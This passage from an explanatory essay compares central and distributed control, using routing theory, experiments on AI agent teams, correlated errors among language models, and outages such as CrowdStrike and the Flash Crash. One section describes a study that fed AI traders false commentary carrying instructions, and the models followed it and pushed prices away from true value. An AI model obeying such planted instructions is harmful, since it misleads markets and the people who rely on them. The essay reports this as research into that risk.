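Nobody is worse off under the plan, but it needs a way to make drivers comply, because anyone on the first road could save almost half an hour by switching. A toll on the second road worth 30 minutes of a driver's time would remove the incentive to switch. The central body then sets only the toll, and drivers choose their own roads.

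In routing, the price of anarchy is the ratio of the average delay when everyone chooses selfishly to the lowest possible average delay. In Pigou's example, it is 1 ÷ 3/4 = 4/3. In *How Bad Is Selfish Routing?* (2002), Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that it never exceeds 4/3 in a road network of any size if the delay on each road is a linear function of its traffic.

A short argument, simpler than the original, derives the number. Let each road's delay be a times its traffic plus b. Let x be the road's traffic when drivers choose their own routes, and y its traffic under the best plan. Let S be the total travel time when drivers choose, and P the total under the plan.

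1. Drivers who choose for themselves are already on the quickest routes at current delays. Rerouting them according to the plan while the delays stayed fixed would therefore not reduce the total, so S is at most the sum of y(ax + b) over all roads.
2. That sum is larger than P by the sum of a × y(x − y).
3. The product y(x − y) is never more than x²/4, so the difference is at most S/4.
4. Hence S ≤ P + S/4, which gives S ≤ (4/3)P.

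The bound compares selfish drivers with a perfect planner. A real planner with old data might produce a plan with an average travel time a third longer than the best one, and would then have no guaranteed advantage over leaving drivers alone. However, the limit of 4/3 no longer holds if delays rise steeply. If the second road takes x¹⁰ hours, it stays fast until it is nearly full. Selfish drivers still take an hour each, but under the best plan drivers average about 17 minutes, a ratio of 3.5.

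Grain prices can also rise steeply when stocks run low, and an agency that hoards to protect its own country raises prices for every other country. Central control could therefore help most in a severe shortage. But that is also when conditions are least predictable and when a government would be most tempted to disobey the central controller.

### Teams of AI agents

Pigou's drivers and Helbing's traffic lights follow simple rules. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested different arrangements of AI agents built on language models. They ran 260 configurations, which combined nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with six sets of test tasks and five arrangements:

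- a single agent that does everything
- independent agents, whose results a program joins together without comparing them
- a centralised team, in which an orchestrator (an agent in charge) hands out work and checks the results
- a decentralised team, whose members debate with one another until they agree
- a hybrid with both an orchestrator and direct contact between members.

Teams usually had three working agents. All arrangements had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget, so a team could not outperform the single agent simply by doing more work. The table gives the single agent's success rate and the relative change from that rate for three kinds of team.

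| Task | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial research | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web search | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

On the sixth set, which consisted of command-line tasks, independent agents did 1.7% better than a single agent and centralised teams did 19.2% worse.

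How easily each task divides explains the extremes. In financial research, one agent can read company filings while another follows the news and a third studies the business, and the orchestrator then combines what they find. To make a wall in Minecraft, an agent looks up the recipe, places the stones and crafts the wall, and each step depends on the one before. A team split this into looking up the recipe, checking the inventory and crafting, although the first two needed hardly any work, and its members spent much of their budget on messages.

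Averaged over all six sets, the success rate was 46.6% for single agents, 46.3% for centralised teams, 47.7% for decentralised teams and 37.0% for independent agents. Only the independent agents were clearly behind, so the results don't show that centralised or decentralised teams are better in general. A single agent that does everything is also closer to a world brain than the "centralised" team is, because that team already divides the work.

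In centralised teams on the web-search tasks, a weak orchestrator with strong helpers did better than a strong orchestrator with weak helpers for all three companies' models. Anthropic's models, for example, scored 42% with the weak orchestrator and 37% with the strong one.

### Why a checking step stops errors

Kim and colleagues estimate that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 7.8 times for decentralised teams and 4.4 times for centralised ones. These figures measure the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on the agents' working records, not the number of failed tasks. Differences in failure rates were much smaller, with independent agents failing at 63% of tasks and single agents at 53%. Error amplification did not significantly predict success once the statistical analysis included the other measures of coordination.

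Checking agents' work before combining it could still plausibly reduce errors. Suppose three agents each write one part of a report, and each part independently has a 10% chance of containing a serious error. If a program joins the parts unchecked, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If someone checks each part first and catches three-quarters of the errors, the chance falls to 1 − 0.975³, or about 7%. A checker can also compare the parts and notice contradictions that no single author could see.

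The agents' records fit this account. Agents left out information they needed in about 24% of cases when they worked independently, 11% when they debated as equals, and 8% when they had an orchestrator. So a team can catch errors without a central authority, as long as someone checks the work before it is used. But more checking was not always better. Coordination failed in 12.4% of cases in hybrid teams, which had both an orchestrator and contact among equals, compared with 1.8% in teams with an orchestrator alone.

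### How far the agent results carry

Kim and colleagues also built a formula to predict how well an arrangement would do. It explained about 37% of the variation in success on configurations it had not been fitted to (R² = 0.373), which is modest. Most of that predictive power has little to do with how the agents were organised, since a simpler formula that used only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached an R² of 0.360.

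The full formula was better at ranking, and picked the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations. But when the researchers tested three newer models on web search (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash), it wrongly predicted that hybrid teams would be best for all three. Centralised or decentralised teams did best instead. The main findings held for these models in 11 of 15 checks.

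One of those findings is that teams help little once a single agent succeeds at more than about 45% of tasks. If this is right, better models should make teams less useful for today's tasks, though people may then set harder ones. The evidence is weaker than Kim and colleagues suggest. The term in their formula that directly tests this effect is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.105) when the analysis accounts for similarity among results from the same set of tasks. Newer models now outperform all those tested, so the 45% threshold in particular may no longer apply.

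The step from these teams to world affairs is much larger. An orchestrator in a software task directs a few helpers that share its goal, and researchers can score its answer and run the task again. A planetary grain authority would direct 100 governments that have their own interests and could refuse to follow it. It could not replay a bad harvest to see whether another plan would have fed more people.

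The distinction between tasks that split easily and tasks that don't is more likely to carry over. Forecasting 100 national harvests splits easily, like the financial research, because separate systems can study separate countries and someone can check their results. Setting the releases is harder to divide, since the right amount for one country depends on what the other 99 release. A single system, or a price that everyone can see, is more useful there.

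## Single points of failure and errors that many systems share

If one system sets the grain releases for 100 countries, they all depend on it to keep running and make correct decisions. Such a system is a single point of failure, a part whose failure stops or corrupts the whole. Dividing the decisions among many systems removes this danger only if those systems fail at different times and make different mistakes, which they often don't.

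### Stopping and being wrong

A decision system can fail by stopping or by giving wrong answers. If the central grain system goes down for a day, all 100 agencies notice at once, and each can repeat last week's release or let an official decide until the system returns. The outage may last much longer if a government orders the supplier to withdraw the model. But if the system overestimates the next world harvest by 10%, every agency gets a normal-looking number and releases too much grain, and perhaps nobody notices until the harvest comes in.

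A spare system can take over when the main one stops. Catching wrong answers requires comparing the main system's answers with those of a second system, which helps only if the second doesn't make the same mistake. The two protections can conflict, because a system that halts whenever the answers disagree gives fewer wrong answers but stops more often.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

The American company CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that protects computers from attack. On Windows, part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and starts early so that it can catch malicious software that loads first. CrowdStrike updates the program itself fairly slowly, but also sends out small files that describe new patterns of attack to look for. One of those files caused the crash. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) gives the steps:

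1. In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a new type of pattern to Falcon. Its definition listed 21 inputs, but the code supplied only 20.
2. The tests missed the mismatch because every test pattern accepted any value for the 21st input, so Falcon never had to look at it. The first patterns that CrowdStrike sent to customers did the same, and worked.
3. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out a pattern that required a particular value for the 21st input. The program that checks new files passed it, because that program also assumed there would be 21 inputs.
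4. Falcon looked for a 21st value that did not exist, read memory beyond the end of the list, and crashed Windows.

The file was live for 78 minutes, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it affected about 8.5 million devices in that time, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The disruption was much larger than that share suggests because many of the machines belonged to organisations that run critical services. At a US House of Representatives hearing, the chair said that the outage had grounded or cancelled thousands of flights worldwide. The US Government Accountability Office's *Cyber Resiliency* (2024) calls it potentially one of the largest IT outages in history.

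Some of the most detailed figures on the outage come from hospitals. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) uses internet scans of US hospital networks, which the team had already been running to detect ransomware attacks. Of the 2,232 hospitals with data, 759 (34%) had disruptions straight after the update. Of the 1,098 services that failed, 239 had a direct role in patient care, such as access to health records, medical scans or fetal monitoring. Most services recovered within six hours, but about 8% were out for more than two days. The network scans show only whether a service responds, so they cannot show how many patients were harmed.

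CrowdStrike could not repair the damage centrally, even though it had distributed the faulty file that way. Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it, but those that had already crashed could not download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand, one at a time. CrowdStrike reported that more than 97% of its Windows installations were back online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, ten days after the 78-minute fault.

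Falcon's customers were a distributed group by most of the five layers described earlier. They owned their computers, kept their own data and employed their own technical staff, but one company could change all their machines at once. Customers could protect themselves against a bad release by running Falcon one or two versions behind the latest, but that choice did not apply to the pattern files.

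CrowdStrike has since given customers more control over when the files arrive and introduced staged rollout, in which a new file goes to a small group of machines first and spreads further only if those keep working. Staged rollout is good at catching crashes, which show up within minutes. It would help less with the overestimated harvest. If five agencies tried a new grain model for a month, they might see nothing wrong, because the error would appear only at the end of the season.

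### Cloud outages

Cloud computing creates similar dependence. On 20 October 2025, an outage at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lasted for hours and affected thousands of customers, according to TechTarget's *If technology breaks, can you keep your business running?*. The cause was a failure in the domain name system (DNS), the directory computers use to find one another's addresses. Services that relied on the directory also failed, including those that verify users' identities, so even a working program could be unreachable. Early estimates of insured losses ranged from $38 million to $581 million, which shows how hard it is to trace the effects of such a failure.

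Nine days later, an outage of more than eight hours at Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, disrupted Microsoft 365 and the AI assistant Copilot. AWS and Microsoft together received more than 60% of the world's spending on rented computing infrastructure in 2024. *IT Disruptions from CrowdStrike's Update* (Cho and Humphreys, 2024), a briefing for the US Congress, warned that disruptions may spread further when a few providers supply the components. Because the two outages happened on different days, a company that could run its service on either cloud and switch quickly had a working option both times.

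### Outages that come close together

In November 2026 at least seven large organisations had outages within about a week. One was the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), whose outage caused the longest nationwide halt to departing flights in 25 years. The government and the companies said that nothing linked the outages, according to an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026). The table combines the explanations in that story with details from Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026).

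| Organisation | Official explanation |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | A hidden defect in a network fix that it began installing in the summer, together with a surge in traffic and reduced server capacity |
| FAA | A new router that flooded the air traffic control network |
| JPMorgan Chase | A software bug that affected its internal hardware |
| Apple | An internal update |
| National Security Agency | A security patch, during scheduled maintenance |

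Unrelated events bunch together more than most people expect. If major outages occur at random, on average once every two weeks, about 1.4% of weeks will have three or more, and the chance of at least one such week in a year is roughly even. Seven in a week would still be very rare at that rate, although reporters also pay more attention to small faults once a run has begun. A security expert quoted in TechRadar's *Yes, it's been the worst week of major outages for 13 years* (2026) said that the timing alone does not establish a common cause.

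Separate failures can still share a background pressure. AI tools now find software flaws much faster than before, and each fix may break something else. Microsoft's security release for November 2026 addressed 1,235 flaws, compared with 63 a year earlier. If such pressure doubled the outage rate in the example to one a week, the expected number of weeks with three or more outages would rise from less than one a year to about four. The Observer writer, who works with technology executives, believes the pressure contributed to some of the November outages but cannot say which. Microsoft said AI did not cause its own outage.

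### What spare systems can do

Suppose 100 grain agencies each have their own system, and each system is down 1% of the time, independently of the others. On average, one agency is without advice at any moment. A central system that is also down 1% of the time has the same average, because it leaves all 100 agencies without advice at once for 1% of the time.

The pattern of failure is very different, though. At least one of the separate systems is down 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), but all 100 are almost never down together. Separate systems are better if an agency without advice can get help from its neighbours, but worse if the plan needs an answer from every country before anyone can act. A central operator may also be able to afford better engineers and machines. If its system were down only 0.1% of the time, the average agency would be without advice for a tenth as long.

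Spare systems reduce the time without advice, up to a point. If an agency has two independent systems and needs only one, it is without advice 0.01% of the time, or just under an hour a year. But if both systems run in a data centre that is out of action 0.1% of the time, the agency is without advice for more than eight and a half hours a year, however many more systems it installs there. The data centre outage is a common cause, a single event that makes several parts fail together.

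### What a majority vote can do

Against wrong answers, an agency can ask several advisers and follow the majority. Suppose it asks five AI systems whether to release grain, and each is independently wrong 10% of the time. The majority is wrong if three, four or five of them are:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

The vote cuts the error rate from 10% to 0.86%. Now suppose that about a fifth of each adviser's errors come from a cause common to all of them, such as a false harvest report that they all read. The report misleads all five on 2% of decisions. On the other 98%, each adviser is independently wrong 8% of the time, which makes a majority wrong about 0.45% of the time. The total is

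0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0045 ≈ 0.024

or about 2.4%, almost three times as much as before, even though each adviser is still wrong about 10% of the time. The table shows what happens with other numbers of advisers.

| Advisers | Wrong majority, independent errors | Wrong majority, a fifth of errors in common |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 2.4% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 2.01% |

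Adding advisers cannot bring the figures in the last column below 2%, because the false report misleads every adviser. Past about five advisers, the agency would gain more from checking the report than from adding another adviser.

The calculation also assumes that the advisers answer separately and honestly, and that the program counting their votes works correctly. That program is itself a single point of failure, and voting gets harder if some advisers may be malicious. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report for Australia's Gradient Institute, lists two ways in which AI agents can lose their independence. In "monoculture collapse", agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs. In "conformity bias", agents that see one another's answers reinforce each other's errors. Collecting the votes before any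 discussion helps with conformity bias but not with monoculture collapse.

### Programs that people wrote separately

Engineers faced the problem of shared errors long before language models. In N-version programming, separate people write the same program from the same specification, and a computer takes a majority vote among the results. The method works well if the programmers make different mistakes.

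In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and Knight and Leveson ran every version on the same million test inputs. Of the 27 versions, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times as many as independent failures would have produced, and on some inputs eight versions failed together.

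Several of the students made mistakes on the same difficult points of geometry, though they had not copied one another. The experiment covered a single program, so it doesn't show how large the overlap would be elsewhere, but it shows that people who work separately can still make the same mistakes. AI companies are even less separate than these students were, because their models learn from much of the same text.

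### How often language models make the same mistake

Correlated error is the tendency of different systems to be wrong on the same cases more often than they would be by chance. Elliot Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two public collections of multiple-choice answers. (Elliot Kim is not the Kim who tested teams of agents.) They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two accurate models agree on most questions by being right.

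| Collection | Models | Questions | Agreement when both are wrong | Agreement if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed about 2 percentage points more often on HELM and 7 points more often on Hugging Face. On HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13 points more often than two models of average accuracy. One pair from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

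These errors also weaken the checking step discussed in the previous section. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark the answers of others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. The overrating was often especially large when both models came from the same company.

The chance figures in the table are probably too low for a fair comparison. They are calculated as if a model that misses the right answer picks among the wrong ones at random. But writers of multiple-choice tests try to make some wrong answers tempting, so two students working independently would often choose the same one.

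### Whether the overlap is only difficulty

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, turn this doubt into a general objection. Monoculture means that all decisions of one kind come from the same algorithm, and researchers usually look for it by asking whether models agree more than independent models would. Jo and colleagues argue that the answer depends on what the researcher expects independent models to do. (Nikhil Garg is an author of both papers, so this is partly a criticism of his own earlier work.)

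Suppose that two advisers have no influence on each other and no hidden source in common. Each is wrong on 2% of easy questions and 18% of hard ones, and half the questions are hard, so each is wrong 10% of the time overall. A researcher who ignores difficulty expects both to be wrong on 1% of questions (0.1 × 0.1). They are both wrong on 1.64%, the average of 0.02² and 0.18², because both do worse on hard questions. The researcher could mistake the excess for evidence that one adviser influences the other or that they have a common source.

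When Jo and colleagues adjusted for the difficulty of each question, most of the apparent correlation in the HELM data disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative. But their second experiment showed that this adjustment can also hide real overlap. They found hardly any excess correlation among OpenAI's models alone, which probably share much of their design and training data. If similar models all miss a question, it is counted as a hard question. The overlap reappeared when they added models from other companies, some of which got those questions right. They also proved that a flexible enough account of difficulty and ability can explain away any pattern of agreement.

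The HELM data therefore cannot show whether the models are independent or all alike. The Hugging Face data are more informative because they include many open models from different developers. These models formed two groups that differed in the questions they got right. The groups roughly matched who had made the models and which earlier models they were built from, but not subjects such as mathematics or reading. Some overlap due to common origins therefore remains despite the objection, though its size is uncertain.

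Joint errors harm an agency that relies on a vote, whatever their cause. If five advisers are wrong on 2% of easy questions and 18% of hard ones, their majority is wrong 2.2% of the time, almost as often as with the false harvest report. The remedy does depend on the cause. More advisers would help here, because each is usually right even on hard questions. But on questions so hard that each adviser is wrong more than half the time, adding advisers would make the majority wrong more often. The harvest failure that no model has seen before may be such a question.

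### How much a crowd of similar models is worth

Many decisions set an amount rather than choose between yes and no, and errors in these amounts can cancel out. If one agency releases a little too much grain and another a little too little, the world price hardly moves. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) studied when errors don't cancel out. They split each agent's action into two parts. The corrective part pushes a price towards its true value, in proportion to how far the price is from that value. The non-corrective part is everything else the agent does, such as following a recent trend.

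Let σ² be the variance of one agent's non-corrective part (its average squared size), N the number of agents, and ρ the average correlation between two agents' non-corrective parts. To find the variance of the average over all agents, add up N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ², and divide by N²:

(Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²) ÷ N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as agents join, but the second does not depend on N, so it sets a floor, like the 2% in the voting example.

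To estimate the floor, Ross and colleagues gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied the gap between price and value, the recent trend, the volatility and analysts' opinions. They averaged each model's five answers to each scenario, subtracted the model's usual response to the gap, and compared the remainders. The variance for a single model was 0.021, and the floor was 0.010.

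These two numbers give a correlation of ρ = 0.010/0.021 ≈ 0.48. The average of n independent models would have a variance of σ²/n, which equals the floor of ρσ² when n = 1/ρ ≈ 2.1. Averaging any number of these correlated models therefore reduces the variance no further than averaging about two independent ones.

| Number of models | Variance with the measured correlation | Variance if independent |
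|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0210 | 0.0210 |
| 2 | 0.0155 | 0.0105 |
| 8 | 0.0114 | 0.0026 |
| 100 | 0.0101 | 0.0002 |

A hundred independent grain agencies would reduce the typical size (the square root of the variance) of the random part of their combined error by 90%, but with this correlation they would reduce it by only about 31%.

The correlation was higher between more capable models. A pair's average capability explained roughly half of the differences in correlation between the 21 pairs, whether capability was measured by a test of knowledge and reasoning or by people's ratings of chatbots. Having the same provider made no significant difference. Ross and colleagues conclude that buying models from more companies would not remove the main source of correlation.

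That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. The models listed in the study come from four companies, two from each, so any seven of them include only three pairs with the same provider. A real effect could easily go unnoticed in so few pairs, and Kim and colleagues found one when they studied hundreds of models. The 21 pairs also provide less information than 21 independent observations, because each model appears in six of them.

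"Non-corrective" doesn't always mean wrong, since two models that both react sensibly to the same analyst's opinion count as correlated. The floor also depends on σ² as well as ρ. If better models deviate less, their floor could fall even while their correlation rises, and the regression on capability covers only the correlation. If each model answered only once, instead of having its answers averaged, it would show more random variation, and a crowd of such models would be equivalent to more than two independent models that were equally noisy. The floor would still be 0.010, because random variation in separate answers adds nothing to what the models have in common.

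### When agreement helps and when it hurts

Correlated behaviour isn't always bad. Ross and colleagues also simulated a market for a single asset whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Some traders bought and sold at random, and the rest were copies of one language model that saw a noisy signal of the true value. The researchers measured the tracking error, the average distance between the price and the true value, as they replaced random traders with copies of the model.

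With accurate information, more AI traders led to better prices for all three models tested, because the signal everyone followed was right. When models made the decisions for all the AI and random traders, the average distance was between 1.3 and 2.1, and the models that traded more aggressively on a gap did best.

The researchers then added eight pieces of commentary to what every AI trader read in every round. Each contained the false claim that the signal overstated the true value by 25–30%, and an instruction to use the lower figure. The tracking error now rose with the number of AI traders. In a market of only AI traders, it reached five to seven times the error of a market of only random traders. The share of orders that pushed the price the right way fell from 100% with neutral commentary to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

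The simulation shows how a shared source can make the same traders dangerous instead of helpful, but it is less informative about how likely this is. The commentary was unanimous and constant, and it came with instructions, whereas real traders could look for other sources. No run gave different traders different false stories, so the results do not separate the harm of misinformation itself from the extra harm of everyone reading the same misinformation. The mathematics implies that separate errors would partly cancel, but the experiment did not test this.

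For grain agencies, the equivalent would be a false report of a record harvest that all 100 AI systems read. Together the systems would empty the world's reserves, even if each had passed every test when tested alone.

### Different models, different data

To see how much a mix of models can help, Ross and colleagues divide the non-corrective part further, into a part shared by one family of models, a part shared by everyone in the same situation, and a part unique to each agent. Suppose these make up 30%, 20% and 50% of the variance. If all the grain agencies use one family, the floor is 50% of a single agency's variance. If they divide equally among five families whose family-specific parts are independent, the 30% shrinks to 6% and the floor falls to 26%. Adding more families could bring the floor close to 20%, but not below it. Only different information, such as separate harvest surveys,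 would reduce the remaining 20%.

Training can also make different model families more alike. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) measured how far groups of models share weaknesses, and found that they shared more after training on the outputs of a common teacher model.

Retraining models on the same data may not stop them from failing on the same cases. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) distinguishes two reasons for these shared failures. Random choices in training can cause an error that another run would avoid. But if the data contain nothing about the case, every run fails.

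Cohen and colleagues' proof uses rare cases of this second kind. Suppose a certain type of drought appears in one harvest record out of 1,000. A random sample of 1,000 records misses it about 37% of the time, and every model trained on that sample then has no example of it to learn from. To reduce that chance to 1%, the developers need about 4,600 records, however many models they train. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case no training method can avoid this need for more data.

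A different adviser can therefore be worth having even if it is less accurate. Suppose a large group of similar models has reached its floor of 0.010, and an outside forecaster has a variance of 0.030, worse than any single model in the group, but makes independent errors. An average that gives the group a weight of three-quarters and the outsider a quarter has a variance of

0.75² × 0.010 + 0.25² × 0.030 = 0.0075

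That is a quarter lower than the floor, and adding more similar models could not achieve this. But an agency choosing one adviser will usually prefer the more accurate one, because it would suffer all the harm from a worse forecast, while the benefit of more varied errors would be spread over all 100 countries.

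## How failures spread among connected systems

Even systems with different models and different data can fail in a cascade, where each failure helps cause the next by overloading or misleading the parts that still work. When one part malfunctions, others can often compensate, which is why Gharbawi argues in *The gathering swarm*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, that distributed AI has no single point of failure. But a part that takes over another's work has a greater load, so compensation can also spread the failure.

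### Ten grain stores

Suppose that ten regional grain stores stand in a ring. Each supplies 1,000 tonnes a week and can handle at most 1,200. A store that faces more demand than this jams and delivers nothing. The effect of a failure depends on where the failed store's customers go.

| Where the customers go | One store fails | Two stores fail |
|---|---|---|
| To all the other stores equally | The other nine carry 10/9 ≈ 1.11 each and cope | The other eight would have to carry 10/8 = 1.25 each, and all fail |
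| To the two neighbouring stores | Each neighbour would have to carry 1.5, and both fail | The same happens in two places |
| Nowhere | One region goes without grain | Two regions go without grain |

In the second row, each of the two neighbours passes its load of 1.5 to the next store along, which then faces 2.5. The failure soon spreads round the whole ring.

In the first row, any one store can fail without any customer going short, but a second failure brings down all ten. If the stores share nothing, the damage is limited to those that fail, but even one failure leaves a region without grain. Mutual help therefore makes failures harder to contain, because the links that carry help also carry the overload.

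The collapse is also far larger than the shortage that caused it. After two failures, the other eight stores could still supply 8 × 1.2 = 9.6 of the 10 units that customers need. If each store refused any load above its limit, only 4% of demand would go unmet. A central controller could ration the grain this way, but so could the stores themselves if they were allowed to turn customers away.

False signals can spread in a similar way. Suppose one agency's AI system wrongly forecasts a bad harvest and holds back grain. The price rises, and the neighbours' systems treat this as a sign of shortage and hold back grain too. The price then rises further, which seems to confirm the original forecast.

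### Networks that lose some of their nodes

*Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) compared how much damage two kinds of network can take, using networks of 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In a random network, most nodes have about the same number of links, while in a "scale-free" network, a few hubs have a great many links and most nodes have only a few.

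Researchers removed nodes from several networks and measured the average shortest path between the remaining nodes. In a scale-free network, removing 5% of the nodes at random made no difference, because most of the removed nodes had few links. Removing the 5% with the most links doubled the average path length. On a map of the internet from the time of the study, removing 2.5% of the nodes at random had no effect, but removing the 2.5% with the most links more than tripled the path length. In a random network, random and targeted removal had nearly the same effect.

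This model assumes that a removed node passes no load to the others, as in the last row of the grain-store table. It shows whether a path still exists but not whether that path can carry the extra traffic, so a network could pass this test and still collapse from overload.

Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, studied two networks that need each other, such as power stations and the computers that control them. Every station depends on one computer, and that computer depends on the same station for electricity. A node also has to belong to the largest connected group in its own network, or it stops working. A cascade then goes like this:

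1. Some power stations fail at random, and their computers stop.
2. The gaps cut other stations off from the main group of the power network. These stations stop, and so do their computers.
3. The loss of those computers cuts more computers off from the main group of their own network, which shuts down more stations.
4. The damage goes back and forth until no more nodes fail or none are left.

The table applies the equations to large random networks with an average of four links per node.

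| Nodes destroyed at the start | Still working in a single network | Still working in two interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |

A single network would shrink gradually but keep working until it had lost 75% of its nodes. The pair collapses suddenly after losing about 39%. An operator who saw 37% of the nodes still working would have little reason to expect one more percentage point of damage to destroy the rest.

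Hubs also no longer protect the networks against random failures, because a hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other. And if the total number of links is fixed, more hubs means more nodes with few links, which are easily cut off.

In the model, every node depends on a partner, has no backup and is never repaired, whereas a real data centre may have its own generators. The 39% threshold therefore should not be applied to real systems. But the mutual dependence is realistic. If grid operators used AI systems to run the power network, and those systems ran in data centres on the same grid, the grid and the AI systems would each need the other in order to recover from a failure.

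### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell sharply and recovered within minutes. The main indices were already down more than 4% that day when they fell another 5–6%, according to the SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, the official report by staff of two US regulators. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported that the fall briefly wiped out $1 trillion.

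The trouble started in the market for E-Mini futures, contracts whose price follows an index of 500 large US companies. At 2:32 pm a large investor launched a program to sell 75,000 of them. The program was set to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time", according to the official report quoted by Mother Jones (2010).

The buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. They built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Like the overloaded grain stores, they passed their excess on to others. Their rapid buying and reselling also added to the trading volume. If the volume doubled, the selling program doubled its sales, even if no new investor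 wanted to buy.

The disruption then spread from futures to individual shares. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices that differed by more than 60% from those moments earlier. Some shares sold for a penny or less and others for as much as $100,000, according to passages of the official report quoted by TraderPlanet.

*The Flash Crash*, a study of the futures market's trading records, found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and had traded the same way on the three previous days. Testing their programs on those days would therefore have revealed no problem. Their behaviour was harmless in a calm market but could worsen a crash once sellers far outnumbered buyers.

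A central safeguard probably helped end the crash. The futures exchange automatically stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds, and its owner, CME Group (2010), said this gave buyers time to return. CME Group has an interest in saying so, but preliminary slides from the SEC (2010) also show the rebound starting from the pause. The timing doesn't prove that buyers would have stayed away without the pause.

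Markets coordinated much less with each other. The stock exchanges slowed trading under their own rules, and some declared "self help", which let an exchange stop sending orders to another that responded too slowly. Two weeks after the crash, CME Group (2010) told the US Senate that circuit breakers needed consistent rules across markets.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

The blackout of 28 April 2025 hit all of mainland Spain and Portugal. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, appointed 49 experts to investigate. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), it was the most severe blackout in Europe for more than 20 years and the first caused by excessively high voltage.

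Generators disconnect automatically to prevent damage when the voltage rises too far. Many also help keep the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, which flows back and forth in the grid without delivering energy. When a generator disconnects, it stops absorbing this power, so the voltage rises for the others and more of them disconnect.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Generators producing 355 megawatts (MW) disconnect in Granada |
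| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW disconnect in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | The Spanish and Portuguese grids fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

The whole sequence took 24 seconds. The voltage in Spain was more than 10% above its reference level for only 16 seconds, according to a section of the final report reproduced in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026).

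At 12:32, Spain had connected about 58% of the capacity of its shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power. The rest might have helped, but staff had to switch it on by hand, which took too long. An automatic defence plan reacted in time, but it worked by cutting off customers. That helps when a grid has too little power, but it does not fix high voltage, and lightly loaded lines tend to push the voltage up further.

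Central coordination had mixed effects. Earlier that day, the French and Spanish operators had followed a joint protocol to calm power swinging back and forth across the grid. The protocol worked, but it also raised the voltage, though still within the permitted range.

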